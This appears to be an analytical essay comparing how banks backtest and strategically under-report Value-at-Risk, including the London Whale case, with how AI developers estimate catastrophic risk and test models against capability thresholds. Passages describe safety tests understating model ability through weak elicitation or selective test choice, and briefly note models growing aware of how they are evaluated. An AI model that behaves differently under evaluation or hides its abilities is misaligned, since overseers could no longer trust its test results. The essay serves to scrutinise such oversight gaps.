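The backtest checks a one-day VaR, while the capital requirement depends on a ten-day VaR. The Committee decided against testing the ten-day figure because large banks change their portfolios so much in ten days that the comparison would mean little. Hendricks and Hirtle add that a year contains only twenty-six separate ten-day periods, which is a small sample for a statistical test.

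With only 26 ten-day periods in a year, even a bad model will often pass. A correct model, which covers 99% of periods, has a 77% chance of getting through a year without an exception (0.99²⁶), and a model that covers only 97% has a 45% chance (0.97²⁶). A year without exceptions would therefore hardly help a supervisor tell them apart. Collecting 250 ten-day results, as many as the daily test uses, would take nearly ten years.

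A bank could pass the daily test and still understate its ten-day risk. A bank that multiplied its one-day figure by √10 assumed that each day's result was independent of the last. If losses tend to follow losses, with a correlation of 0.3 from one day to the next, the true ten-day VaR is about 32% higher than the scaled figure, yet the bank still averages 2.5 daily exceptions a year. Regulators used the multiplier to cover this gap and several others. So even in banking, where there is a result every day, the number that set the capital requirement was partly an extrapolation from the tested one-day figure.

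### How to build a risk estimate for AI

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method for estimating the harm that AI could help people cause. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Both papers come mainly from SaferAI, the organisation behind some of the criteria for scoring developers' frameworks. In one of the nine attacks, a gang of about ten people gets into a small company's systems through a flaw in its web software, steals its data, locks its computers with ransomware and demands around $100,000.

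1. The modellers choose scenarios. Their example lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, and they keep a few that are plausible, have mostly happened before and could become easier with AI.
2. They break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They split the chance of success further into the stages of an attack, such as getting in and spreading through the network.
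3. They estimate each factor for a world without AI, using incident reports and industry statistics.
4. They pick test results that indicate how much an AI model could help. The cyber study uses Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which is based on flaws in real software.
5. They ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given test task, and all the easier ones, but nothing harder.
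6. They combine the answers by simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times, which produces a range for the yearly damage.

The third step already involves a lot of judgement. To estimate how many gangs carry out this attack, Murray and colleagues start from about 700 groups that rent ransomware from its makers. They assume that roughly 200 of these are the right size, that 40% of those 200 attack companies of this size, that 40% of those attackers both steal and lock data, and that 29% of the gangs still left break in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine gangs, which they round to ten, with a range from 1 to 40. They estimate that each gang makes 200 attempts a year, with a range from 75 to 500. The most likely total is 2,000 attempts a year, but it would be 75 if both figures were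 at the bottom of their ranges and 20,000 if both were at the top.

Errors in the other factors multiply in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of attempts succeed and that each success costs $500,000:

10 × 200 × 1% × $500,000 = $10 million a year.

An expert who thinks AI raises each of the four factors by half would estimate that it multiplies the damage by 1.5⁴, or about five, to $50 million. An expert who thinks AI raises each factor by a quarter would estimate $24 million. A mild disagreement about each factor therefore makes one total about twice the other.

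The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make these estimates, and only nine accepted. For the ransomware scenario, each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented specialists.

With the AI of late 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, where human experts and an AI model both gave estimates, the experts expected a much larger increase, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. They and the model nearly agreed on the chance of success at each stage, with an average gap of under 6%, but the model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The average of the experts' results lay above the middle half of the simulated outcomes because a minority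 of very high values determined it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Banks' VaR models commonly differed by 30% to 50% on the same portfolio, so a factor of ten is a much wider disagreement. A bank could also find out within a year or two whether its model was badly wrong.

Some checking against events may be possible for cybercrime, which causes losses all the time. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, the model is probably wrong. This is an advantage over a threshold that only forbids AI from helping attackers "significantly". But the loss data are poor. The sources Murray and colleagues use put the average payout to users of LockBit, once the largest ransomware service, at about $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025, after police had disrupted it. When payouts can fall by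 five-sixths in a year for reasons unrelated to AI, a doubling caused by AI would be hard to detect. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) add that damage estimates vary widely between sources. They also expect the comparison with attacks made without AI to become harder as more attackers use it.

### Thirty thousand quiet years

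For AI catastrophes, the only record so far is that none has happened. The evidence in such a record is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in any one year, and suppose the years are independent and equally risky. The chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual standard, a statistician rules out any value of p that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives solves

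(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To support a limit of one in 10,000 per year, a developer would need 3/n = 1/10,000, or about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. A single catastrophe during that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 years.

ChatGPT was released about four years ago. With no catastrophe in four years, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% on the annual probability of one, so the record rules out only the belief that a catastrophe was more likely than not each year.

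Counting each developer separately makes the record longer. Ten developers over four years provide 40 developer-years, which lowers the bound to about 7% per developer. Aviation benefits from such pooling because thousands of similar aircraft fly every day. But AI developers replace their models within months, and a year with a weak model provides little evidence about a year with a strong one. Developers' failures may also be linked, in which case their records would not be fully independent evidence.

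If the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe really were one in 10,000, the chance of one within five years would be only 0.05%, so a single catastrophe in that time would discredit the estimate about as thoroughly as ten exceptions in a year discredit a VaR model. But a bank normally survives ten exceptions and can then correct its model, while the evidence against the AI estimate would be the disaster that the limit was supposed to prevent.

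### Forecasts that events won't settle

Without a usable record, people rely on forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that shows four leading AI models' estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity. A few months earlier, the institute had asked its panel of human experts a similar question.

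| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median of four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI models' estimates also differed from one another. For 2050, Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The institute contrasts the experts' figures with a much higher one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which it describes as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Extinction is far worse than the outcome in the table, so the gap would presumably be wider if both figures were for the same outcome.

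Spread evenly over the years to 2050, the experts' 2% comes to about one in 1,200 per year and the AI models' 6% to about one in 400. Amodei's 25%, spread over 25 years, comes to about one in 90. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 260 years without such an event to rule out Amodei's figure and about 1,200 to rule out the AI models' figure, so a clean record will not settle this disagreement in time to be useful.

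The AI models' forecasts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01% over the next twelve months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. The forecasts therefore imply that the average yearly risk after the first year is about fourteen times the first-year risk. If these forecasts are right, a 2027 without a catastrophe will tell us very little about the risk in 2030.

A good record on other questions is some reason to trust a forecaster. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test. But a test can score only questions that have been resolved, and nobody knows whether skill on those carries over to unprecedented catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues also think it is circular to ask AI models to estimate the danger from AI, especially as the models become more aware of how people evaluate them.

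### Testing the steps instead

Nuclear engineers could not wait thousands of years to see how often reactors melt down, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 divided a meltdown into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. A defender of AI risk estimates can similarly reply that many of the steps towards a catastrophe can be tested, even if the catastrophe itself cannot. Near misses and minor incidents would supply further evidence.

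Counting near misses does not by itself shorten the time needed to check the figure. Suppose AI systems cause 20 serious incidents a year, any of which could grow into a catastrophe. To meet a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years, no more than one incident in 200,000 can become a catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate from experience takes 600,000 incidents without a catastrophe, which at 20 a year is again 30,000 years.

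Breaking the path into steps helps only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose three independent safeguards stand between an incident and a catastrophe, and each fails one time in 60. All three then fail together once in 60³ = 216,000 incidents, which meets the limit. About 180 trials without a failure are enough to support a failure rate of one in 60, so a developer could test all three with 540 trials instead of 600,000.

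The condition is independence, and separate tests of each safeguard can't establish it. If some common weakness defeats all three safeguards once in 1,000 incidents, the true risk is more than 200 times the estimate, and 180 trials of one safeguard would probably never reveal it. Jackson and colleagues consider such links likely, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from detection. They report that most current risk models nevertheless assume independence. Modelling the links is laborious, because ten factors have 45 pairs that might be related. (The SaferAI cyber models reduce the problem by asking for the chance of each stage given success at the stage before, but they still treat the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success.)

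The workshop's most practical suggestion is to test parts of a risk model with controlled trials. Developers already run uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with an AI model's help. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing the results of these studies with the risk model's estimate before using them as inputs to the model, which is a small-scale backtest. Such a trial could show within weeks that an estimate is badly wrong.

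Trials of individual attack stages would still leave the final risk figure imprecise. If 30 out of 100 novices with AI assistance completed one stage, the true success rate would probably lie between 21% and 39%. If an attack had five stages with that same result, and the trials erred in the same direction at every stage, its chance of success could be as low as 0.04% or as high as 0.9%. Some trials also can't be run. No one can recruit a government's best hackers for a realistic experiment on how much AI would help them spy, and a trial that measured the success of a biological attack would be a crime. For cyberattacks, testers can at least let an AI model attempt a whole attack on a simulated network, which also tests how the stages affect one another.

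Even perfect tests of every step would cover only the paths to disaster that someone had thought of. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk, while a limit requires an upper bound. The bank's backtest did not have this weakness, because it counted every exception, whatever the cause.

The workshop participants also favoured building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing their results. Even when the models give different estimates of a risk, the same safeguard may reduce it most in all of them, and a developer can act on that. Similar estimates are weaker evidence than they seem if the models share data and assumptions. Banks' VaR models, for example, gave similarly low estimates of risk in the spring of 2007, shortly before the financial crisis.

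Bank supervisors also had to extrapolate from events they could count to events too rare to count. They tested losses that should occur once in 100 days but wanted protection against losses expected perhaps once in 100,000 days, which are 1,000 times rarer. In the example with 20 incidents a year, the catastrophe is 200,000 times rarer than the incidents. Tests of the intermediate steps can narrow that gap, but judgement still has to cover far more than the multiplier of three did for banks.

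The incident count is uncertain. According to Jackson and colleagues, near misses are poorly documented, and existing records often omit which AI tools an attacker used. The participants cited NASA's reporting system for aviation incidents as a possible model. It offers a neutral place to send reports because companies had been reluctant to share their data directly with the regulator.

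## Do banks and AI developers report their own risk truthfully?

A bank that understates its VaR can hold less capital now, and it faces a penalty later only if its losses reveal the error. In *Banks' Next Top Model*, Sizova (2021) treats this trade-off as the central problem of regulating banks through their own models, because the bank knows its true risk and the supervisor doesn't.

Under-reporting risk can give a bank months of lower capital requirements before penalties begin. Suppose the bank with the $100 million portfolio and a ten-day VaR of $7.4 million reports a VaR that is 20% too low. Its capital requirement falls immediately from $22 million to less than $18 million. If returns follow a bell curve, losses exceed the reported VaR on about 3.1% of days instead of 1%. The bank can expect nearly eight of these exceptions in a year, and it has roughly a 90% chance of at least five,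 the number that triggers penalties. On average, the fifth exception comes after 160 trading days, or nearly eight months.

With eight exceptions, the multiplier rises from 3 to 3.75. The requirement is then

3.75 × 0.8 × $7.4 million ≈ $22 million,

which is what the bank would have held if it had told the truth all along. Apart from the supervisor's questions, the penalty takes back the saving and adds nothing to it. The bank has in effect borrowed over $4 million of capital for most of a year without interest. If it now corrects its model, its requirement jumps to nearly $28 million until the old exceptions drop out of the twelve-month count, so it even has a reason to put off the correction.

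Such a loan is worth little to a bank with plenty of capital, but a bank short of capital may value it highly, because in eight months it might earn profits or sell new shares at a better price. If the bank fails first, it never pays the penalty.

### Sixteen banks, 2002 to 2013

If this reasoning is right, banks should understate their risk most when their capital is low. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) tested this in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, using the public filings of sixteen large commercial banks from the United States, Canada and Europe. Their main sample has 497 observations, each giving one bank's 99% VaR and number of exceptions for one quarter.

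A correct model should average 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days. The banks averaged 0.54, but that figure combines three very different periods, so it doesn't by itself show that they reported honestly and a little cautiously. The last column of the table shows how wrong VaR would have to be to produce each count if daily results followed a bell curve.

| Period | Exceptions per quarter | Implied error in VaR |
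|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 | 28% too high |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 | 15% too low |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 | 21% too high |
| Whole sample | 0.54 | 2% too high |

Exceptions are useful for this test because, with honest reporting, their number doesn't depend on how much risk a bank takes. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR and still exceed it on only one day in a hundred. A link between low capital and frequent exceptions therefore needs an explanation other than risk-taking.

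Begley and colleagues found such a link. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. A difference of one standard deviation is large, equivalent to equity falling from 6% of assets to about 3.7%. They estimate that the additional exceptions correspond to a VaR about 20% too low, which would cut the bank's capital requirement for market risk by a fifth. That requirement averaged about $1.7 billion at the sampled banks in 2008, so the reduction would be more than $300 million.

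The link was also stronger where a bank had more to gain. It was concentrated in banks with large trading businesses relative to their equity. It was also nearly twice as strong after a bank's share price had fallen by 5% or more, when selling new shares is unattractive. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, a bank with one standard deviation less equity had 4.35 more exceptions.

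### Bad motives or bad models?

A bank can also have many exceptions because its model is poor. To allow for this, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average, which removes lasting differences in skill, and with other banks in the same quarter, which removes shocks that hit every bank. But a bank that had overlooked a risk in its mortgage holdings would lose money in the crisis, see its equity fall, and keep having exceptions until it repaired the model. Low capital and frequent exceptions would then occur together without any intent to deceive.

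The two explanations can be told apart near the boundary between the green and yellow zones, where the incentive to report a high VaR changes sharply but the quality of the models should change only gradually. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay in the green zone if it is careful, so it has a strong reason to report a high VaR. A bank with four or more will probably be in the yellow zone anyway, so it has less to lose from another exception.

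Among banks with two to seven exceptions in the previous three quarters, those above the boundary averaged 2.48 exceptions in the next quarter, almost five times as many as the 0.50 for those below it. If bad models had simply stayed bad, the ratio would be about two, because a bank with five exceptions in three quarters has about twice the rate of a bank with two or three. When Begley and colleagues tried false boundaries at other points, they found no meaningful jump.

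This test is clever but uses very little data. Only 24 of its 445 observations fall in the yellow group. Those 24 contain about 57 exceptions, and a single quarter can contribute as many as 13. The main result also depends on the crisis. Without the period from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the link between equity and exceptions is indistinguishable from zero once each bank is compared with itself in other quarters and with its peers in the same quarter.

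Slow models could account for many of the crisis exceptions. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied daily figures that five large American banks gave the Federal Reserve. The banks' models used an average of about three years of price data, which were typically about a month out of date. At two of the banks, VaR rose very slowly throughout the crisis despite continued large losses. A standard statistical formula that reacts to a bank's recent trading results produced fewer exceptions than the banks' models.

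Begley and colleagues show that VaR was least reliable at weakly capitalised banks in a crisis, when supervisors most needed it. Their account of why is less convincing. The two explanations, deliberate underreporting and slow models, also overlap, because a bank short of capital benefits from leaving a slow model alone, even if nobody there decides to mislead anyone.

### Choosing a softer model

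A bank can lower its VaR by choosing among methods that the rules allow. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, compiles the choices that seventeen large banks disclosed between 2002 and 2019. Banks that used Monte Carlo simulation reported a VaR about 10% higher than banks that used other methods, by the most cautious estimate. Banks that used more than the required year of price history reported a VaR about 50% higher. Banks that scaled up a one-day VaR reported about 13% more than those that calculated a ten-day VaR directly, although in theory scaling can understate the risk.

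Banks with low equity were about 30% less likely to make the choices that raised VaR, and they were seldom penalized for it. Banks without Monte Carlo simulation had more exceptions than banks with it, but usually not enough to leave the green zone. Leaving it takes an average of 1.25 exceptions per quarter, and the whole sample averaged 0.35. Outside a crisis, a bank could use a model that produced a lower VaR, hold less capital and still pass the backtest.

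The size of these effects is uncertain because banks rarely changed their methods. Only one of the seventeen changed the length of its price history, so the 50% figure compares different banks, which may have held different portfolios. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), a later version of the study, partly answers this objection by reporting that banks with a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less of it.

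Supervisors could limit this behaviour when they looked closely. The banks disclosed 252 model changes large enough to need a supervisor's approval, and about 60% of the new models lowered required capital. Banks with low equity were less likely than others to move to a stricter model, but no more likely to get approval for a looser one. In countries with more supervisors per bank, weak and strong banks chose more similar models. Mariathasan and colleagues take this as a sign that weak banks use looser models when they are free to.

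### Fees that hide losses

Banks could also make the backtest easier to pass by leaving customer fees and intraday trading profits in the results. In *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) read the annual reports of the world's 200 largest commercial banks for 2005 to 2008 and found that fewer than 6% of the banks excluded both.

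Banks with clean results averaged 6.12 exceptions, compared with 3.18 for the whole sample. Under the regulators' zones, 23.5% of models failed when banks tested them on clean results, compared with 10.8% when the results included both fees and daytime trading. Frésard and colleagues roughly estimate that including the extra income could cut an average bank's capital for market risk by 17%.

Including fees and daytime trades in a backtest can either lower or raise the number of exceptions. La Caixa, a Spanish bank, published its results both ways. In 2007 it had eight exceptions on clean results, which exclude fees and daytime trades, and three when these were included. In 2008 it had five on clean results and nine with fees and daytime trades included, because its daytime trading had become so volatile that it added losses.

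None of this broke the original American rule. When regulators proposed requiring clean results in 2006, most leading American banks agreed that this made more sense but said it would be extremely burdensome. O'Brien and Szerszen note that the United States excluded fees starting in 2013. This complicates Sizova's finding that American banks reported lower risk and had more exceptions after the 2013 rules took effect. Excluding fees could by itself have raised the number of exceptions, though it would not explain the lower reported risk.

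### One borrower, two estimates

Lending allows a cleaner test, because two banks often lend to the same company and must both estimate the chance that it will default within a year. When Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, large banks moved their loans to the model-based approach one portfolio at a time, as the supervisor approved each model. For some years, a bank's estimates therefore affected its required capital for some loans but not for others.

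In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared banks' estimates of the same company's chance of default in the same year. Estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined the bank's required capital. For example, if a bank whose estimate had no effect on its capital put a company's chance of default at 0.50%, a bank whose estimate did affect its capital would put it at 0.36% to 0.39%. A difference in true risk cannot explain the gap, because the estimates were for the same companies. Using actual default rates would have raised the banks' required capital for all loans under the model-based approach by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

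The banks seem to have known that these loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on them. But Behn and colleagues found that the estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new approach, so banks do not seem to have gone back and lowered them. Banks understated risk more on loans they issued after the reform, and the gap between required capital and actual losses was wider under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion.

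American data support the same conclusion. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the risk estimates that different banks gave for loans they had made jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower chances of default on the same loan. Average default estimates from a low-capital and a high-capital bank could differ by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by a third.

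Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, because bolder bankers might both hold less capital and see less risk. A bank's risk estimates were still lower when its capital was lower. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on the loans less well, which suggests that their estimates left out information the banks used to set those rates. Both findings also appear in the published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018).

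Banks' risk estimates also differ for innocent reasons. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large American banks rated the same loans very differently, but only a few set their default estimates systematically higher or lower than the others. A supervisor who treated every low estimate as an attempt to hold less capital would often be wrong.

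### Banks that reported too much risk

In calm years, most banks instead overstated their risk. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Perignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks. Correct 99% models would have produced about 74 exceptions, but the banks had two. The study estimates that the banks overstated their VaR by between 19% and 79%, and attributes this partly to extreme caution and partly to underestimating how much diversification reduced their risk.

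Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, had found much the same at six large American banks between January 1998 and March 2000. Losses exceeded VaR on less than half a percent of days. At four of the banks, the average VaR was 1.6 to more than three times the loss it was supposed to estimate. But almost all the losses that exceeded VaR came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, and they were large. At one bank, they exceeded VaR by an average of more than three times the bank's average VaR.

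A healthy bank can overstate its VaR without tying up much capital. Even in 2008, capital for market risk averaged only about 4% of core capital at the banks that Begley and colleagues studied, so a VaR that was 28% too high would have tied up less than 1% of core capital. In return, the bank avoids exceptions and the questions that follow them. When capital runs short, the same bank has a reason to give up its safety margin. Banks may therefore report too much risk in good years and too little in bad ones.

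Models that adjust slowly would produce the same pattern even if banks had no motive to misreport their risk. A VaR based on several years of prices stays too high after markets calm down and too low after they become volatile. In the autumn of 1998, the American banks' VaRs ranged from 20% below to 30% above their levels of the previous three months. The risk estimate from a formula that Berkowitz and O'Brien fitted to the banks' trading results rose by 80% to 250% at most of the banks whose losses had exceeded their VaR. Fee income also made the calm years look calmer.

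Banks that overstated their risk for years may therefore still have under-reported it in the crisis. The overstatement shows only that a bank with its own model doesn't always report as little risk as it can. A good long-run average is a poor test of honesty, because a bank can average 0.54 exceptions a quarter and still mislead its supervisor in the few quarters that matter.

### What a low reading is worth to a developer

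An AI developer close to a capability threshold can have much more at stake than a bank. Anthropic's policy until February 2026 would have required protection against theft by state-backed attackers for any model that crossed one of the higher thresholds. The employee who led the policy's rewrite, writing in a personal capacity, thought the company could meet such a standard in time only by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models almost as severely. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross those thresholds within two years.

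Because so much depends on the answer, a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. The same employee described a distorting pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments as one of the problems with the old policy. This is direct testimony that people inside a developer felt the incentive, which the bank studies can only infer from data. However, the employee was also arguing for loosening the policy, and did not say that anyone gave a false assessment.

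An AI developer's later penalty is also much less certain than a bank's. An understated VaR usually shows up in trading losses within months. A dangerous ability that testers missed may go unnoticed until a user finds it or it contributes to harm. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to be required to publish a framework.

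A bank near the green-yellow boundary protects itself by reporting more risk, but a developer near a capability threshold protects itself by finding less ability in its model. The AI laws in California, New York and the European Union contain nothing like the banks' rising multiplier.

### Weak elicitation

Anthropic's public log of policy changes includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). The company named chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N sampling, in which the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best one.

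Leaving out the second can change a result completely. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure. A malicious user who can make ten independent attempts, and can recognise a success, will succeed with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The AI model is the same in both cases, and each test record is accurate. The measured risk falls without anyone reporting a false number, as it does when a bank picks a risk model that gives lower estimates.

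Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and began to track such gaps. It also disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin in its policy, a sixfold increase in scale. Both shortfalls made it more likely that the company would miss a threshold crossing. Anthropic also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late to improve elicitation. It then lengthened the permitted interval between rounds from three months to six. Developers can test better if they don't have to rush, but a model may improve a great deal in six months.

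Incompetence or haste seems a more likely cause of the 2024 gaps than strategy. Anthropic published the gaps itself, and if its models were then as far from the thresholds as it believed, it had little to gain from low test scores. Still, outsiders learned of the gaps only because the company chose to disclose them, and they could not have told from a test score alone how hard the testers had tried.

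By 2026, models were closer to the thresholds and the tests were less decisive. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. But it wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Bank data give reason to worry about that subjectivity. Behn and colleagues found the largest discrepancies where banks had the most discretion, and Plosser and Santos found more bias in estimates for private companies, about which outsiders know less.

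Anthropic made its own judgement matter less in this case. If the model had crossed the threshold, the policy would have required the company to document the main risks from a model with harmful goals and how it had dealt with them. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Since it did much of the work anyway, it gained less from concluding that the model was below the threshold.

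### Evidence that developers under-report

The evidence on AI developers shows that they have an incentive to understate risk and that some of their tests could have understated a model's abilities. It does not show that developers tested less thoroughly when they had more to lose, so it is weaker than the evidence on banks, where Begley and colleagues found a link between low capital and exceptions.

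Developers have sometimes reported the higher risk level when in doubt. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for a new model because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model's biological risk was low, although it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. OpenAI was similarly cautious about Astra's hacking ability in August 2026. Both companies still released the models, so their decisions resemble a healthy bank's cautiously high VaR. They show that developers will report high risk when they can bear the consequences, but not what developers would do if a high reading meant stopping for years.

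Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold is ambiguous in the same way. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped the rule that would have burdened it most after such a finding. It may have been more willing to report the finding once that rule was gone, but its models had also improved a great deal in those months.

Selective reporting would be hard to detect from published results. Suppose a model is right at a threshold, and each of five equally good tests has an even chance of putting it below. The chance that at least one does so is

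1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%.

A developer that chooses which test to rely on after testing can therefore almost always find one that supports release, and can describe that test truthfully. Choosing tests and pass marks in advance prevents this only if they are binding.

Nobody can count exceptions for AI catastrophes, but researchers could compare estimates with each other, as the two lending studies did. Behn and colleagues compared estimates that affected capital with estimates that didn't. AI developers also test their models for two purposes. High scores on the benchmarks they publish at launch attract customers, while high scores on safety assessments can delay a release. If a developer gave its model more attempts, better tools or more time to reason on benchmarks than on safety assessments, for tasks of similar difficulty, that would be evidence of strategic under-elicitation.

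Plosser and Santos compared several banks' estimates for the same loan. The AI equivalent is to have people with different interests assess the same model. METR's review of Anthropic's research threshold did this and showed little sign of bias, because most of the relevant researchers at the two organisations leaned towards the same answer. One comparison can't establish a pattern, and a wider study would need unredacted reports from several developers, along with records of how many attempts, which tools and how much computing power each test allowed.

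## What happens to a limit when it is about to bind?

A bank close to a risk limit can sell some of its positions to stay below it. It can also raise the limit or change how it measures risk, which may be justified if the old limit or measure was wrong. JPMorgan Chase did both in January 2012, and the portfolio that had pushed it over the limit went on to lose at least $6.2 billion. AI developers have also revised limits that their models were approaching. They usually publish their reasons, so outsiders can judge whether those reasons would persuade someone who did not want the limit to move.

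### Four days in January

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will pay their debts. The trades were large enough to move the market, and the press called the trader behind them the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs the case from nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded conversations.

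The pressure to lower the portfolio's risk figures began before the portfolio breached any VaR limit. In late 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets ahead of stricter capital rules. On 22 December Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the traders, sent the head of the office, Ina Drew, a plan to cut them by $13 billion. Changes to three risk models would supply $7 billion of the cut, and trading the portfolio down only $2 billion. Changing the models was cheaper than selling positions, which the traders estimated would cost $400 million to $516 million, according to a letter to bank regulators from the subcommittee's chairman, Carl Levin (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2012; the letter's contents date it to 2013).

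One of the three models calculated VaR. Its author, Patrick Hagan, was an analyst who worked with the traders and had never designed a VaR model. He built a 99% version for capital and then adapted it for the one-day 95% VaR that the bank used for its internal limits. Those limits were $95 million for the office and $125 million for the whole bank. In early January the traders bought more protection against corporate defaults, which raised VaR, and from 16 to 19 January the office exceeded both limits.

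The subcommittee found no significant action to reduce VaR except changing the model. On 20 January the office's chief risk officer told the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, that the new model would cut the portfolio's VaR by 44%. Three days later Hogan and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, each replied "I approve" to a request to raise the bankwide limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Dimon later said he could normally make such a decision in seconds. On 30 January the bank approved the new model and applied it to the figures for 27 January. The office's VaR fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million.

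The office's permanent limit stayed at $95 million. Because the new model's value-at-risk estimate was half the old model's, this gave the traders as much room as a $190 million limit would have under the old model. The bank had considered lowering the limit to $70 million, but Drew told the subcommittee that "everything can't happen at once".

By the end of March the portfolio had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion, measured by the net face value of its contracts. On 6 April the new model gave a VaR of $68 million, while the old one would have given $192 million. Since late January the old model's figure had risen by $60 million and the new model's by $2 million. Both figures were far below the portfolio's largest daily loss in the period that followed, which was $570 million. In May the bank went back to the old model.

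### The traders' case against the old model

The traders thought the old model exaggerated their risk, and they had some evidence. Hagan told the subcommittee that the bank had not once lost more than its VaR in the previous year. A correct 95% model should produce 12 or 13 exceptions in 250 days. If the days are independent, the chance of none at all is

0.95²⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 370,000.

The old model almost certainly overstated the bank's risk that year, but the record covered the whole bank, so it is less clear whether the model overstated the risk of this portfolio.

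The breach was not the only reason for the new model. Hagan began work on it in the summer of 2011, and the bank says it needed a model that met new Basel rules. He wrote that his model was conservative and thought it might produce higher readings than the old one.

Errors may have caused much of the fall in VaR. Hagan had no database to feed the model, so he entered trading data into several spreadsheets by hand, which often took hours a day. The bank's inquiry found calculation errors, one of which probably halved the volatility that the model used. The VaR reading had dropped by half on the first day, and Hagan appeared surprised when investigators told him.

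An error like that can happen without bad intent, but the office wanted a lower figure and nobody challenged the one it got. The reaction to a high figure from another model was very different. That model, the comprehensive risk measure, estimated how much the portfolio could lose in a year of severe market stress, at 99% confidence, and fed into the bank's capital requirement. Its estimate rose from just under $2 billion on 4 January to $3.2 billion two weeks later. Technical problems then stopped the calculation for five weeks, and the next result, for 22 February, was $6.3 billion.

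Peter Weiland, the office's chief market risk officer, wrote that the numbers "look like garbage". The bank's head of model development replied that the model had not changed and that the increase came from $33 billion of new positions. Martin-Artajo disputed both the positions and the method. In the second half of March, the traders made some of their largest purchases.

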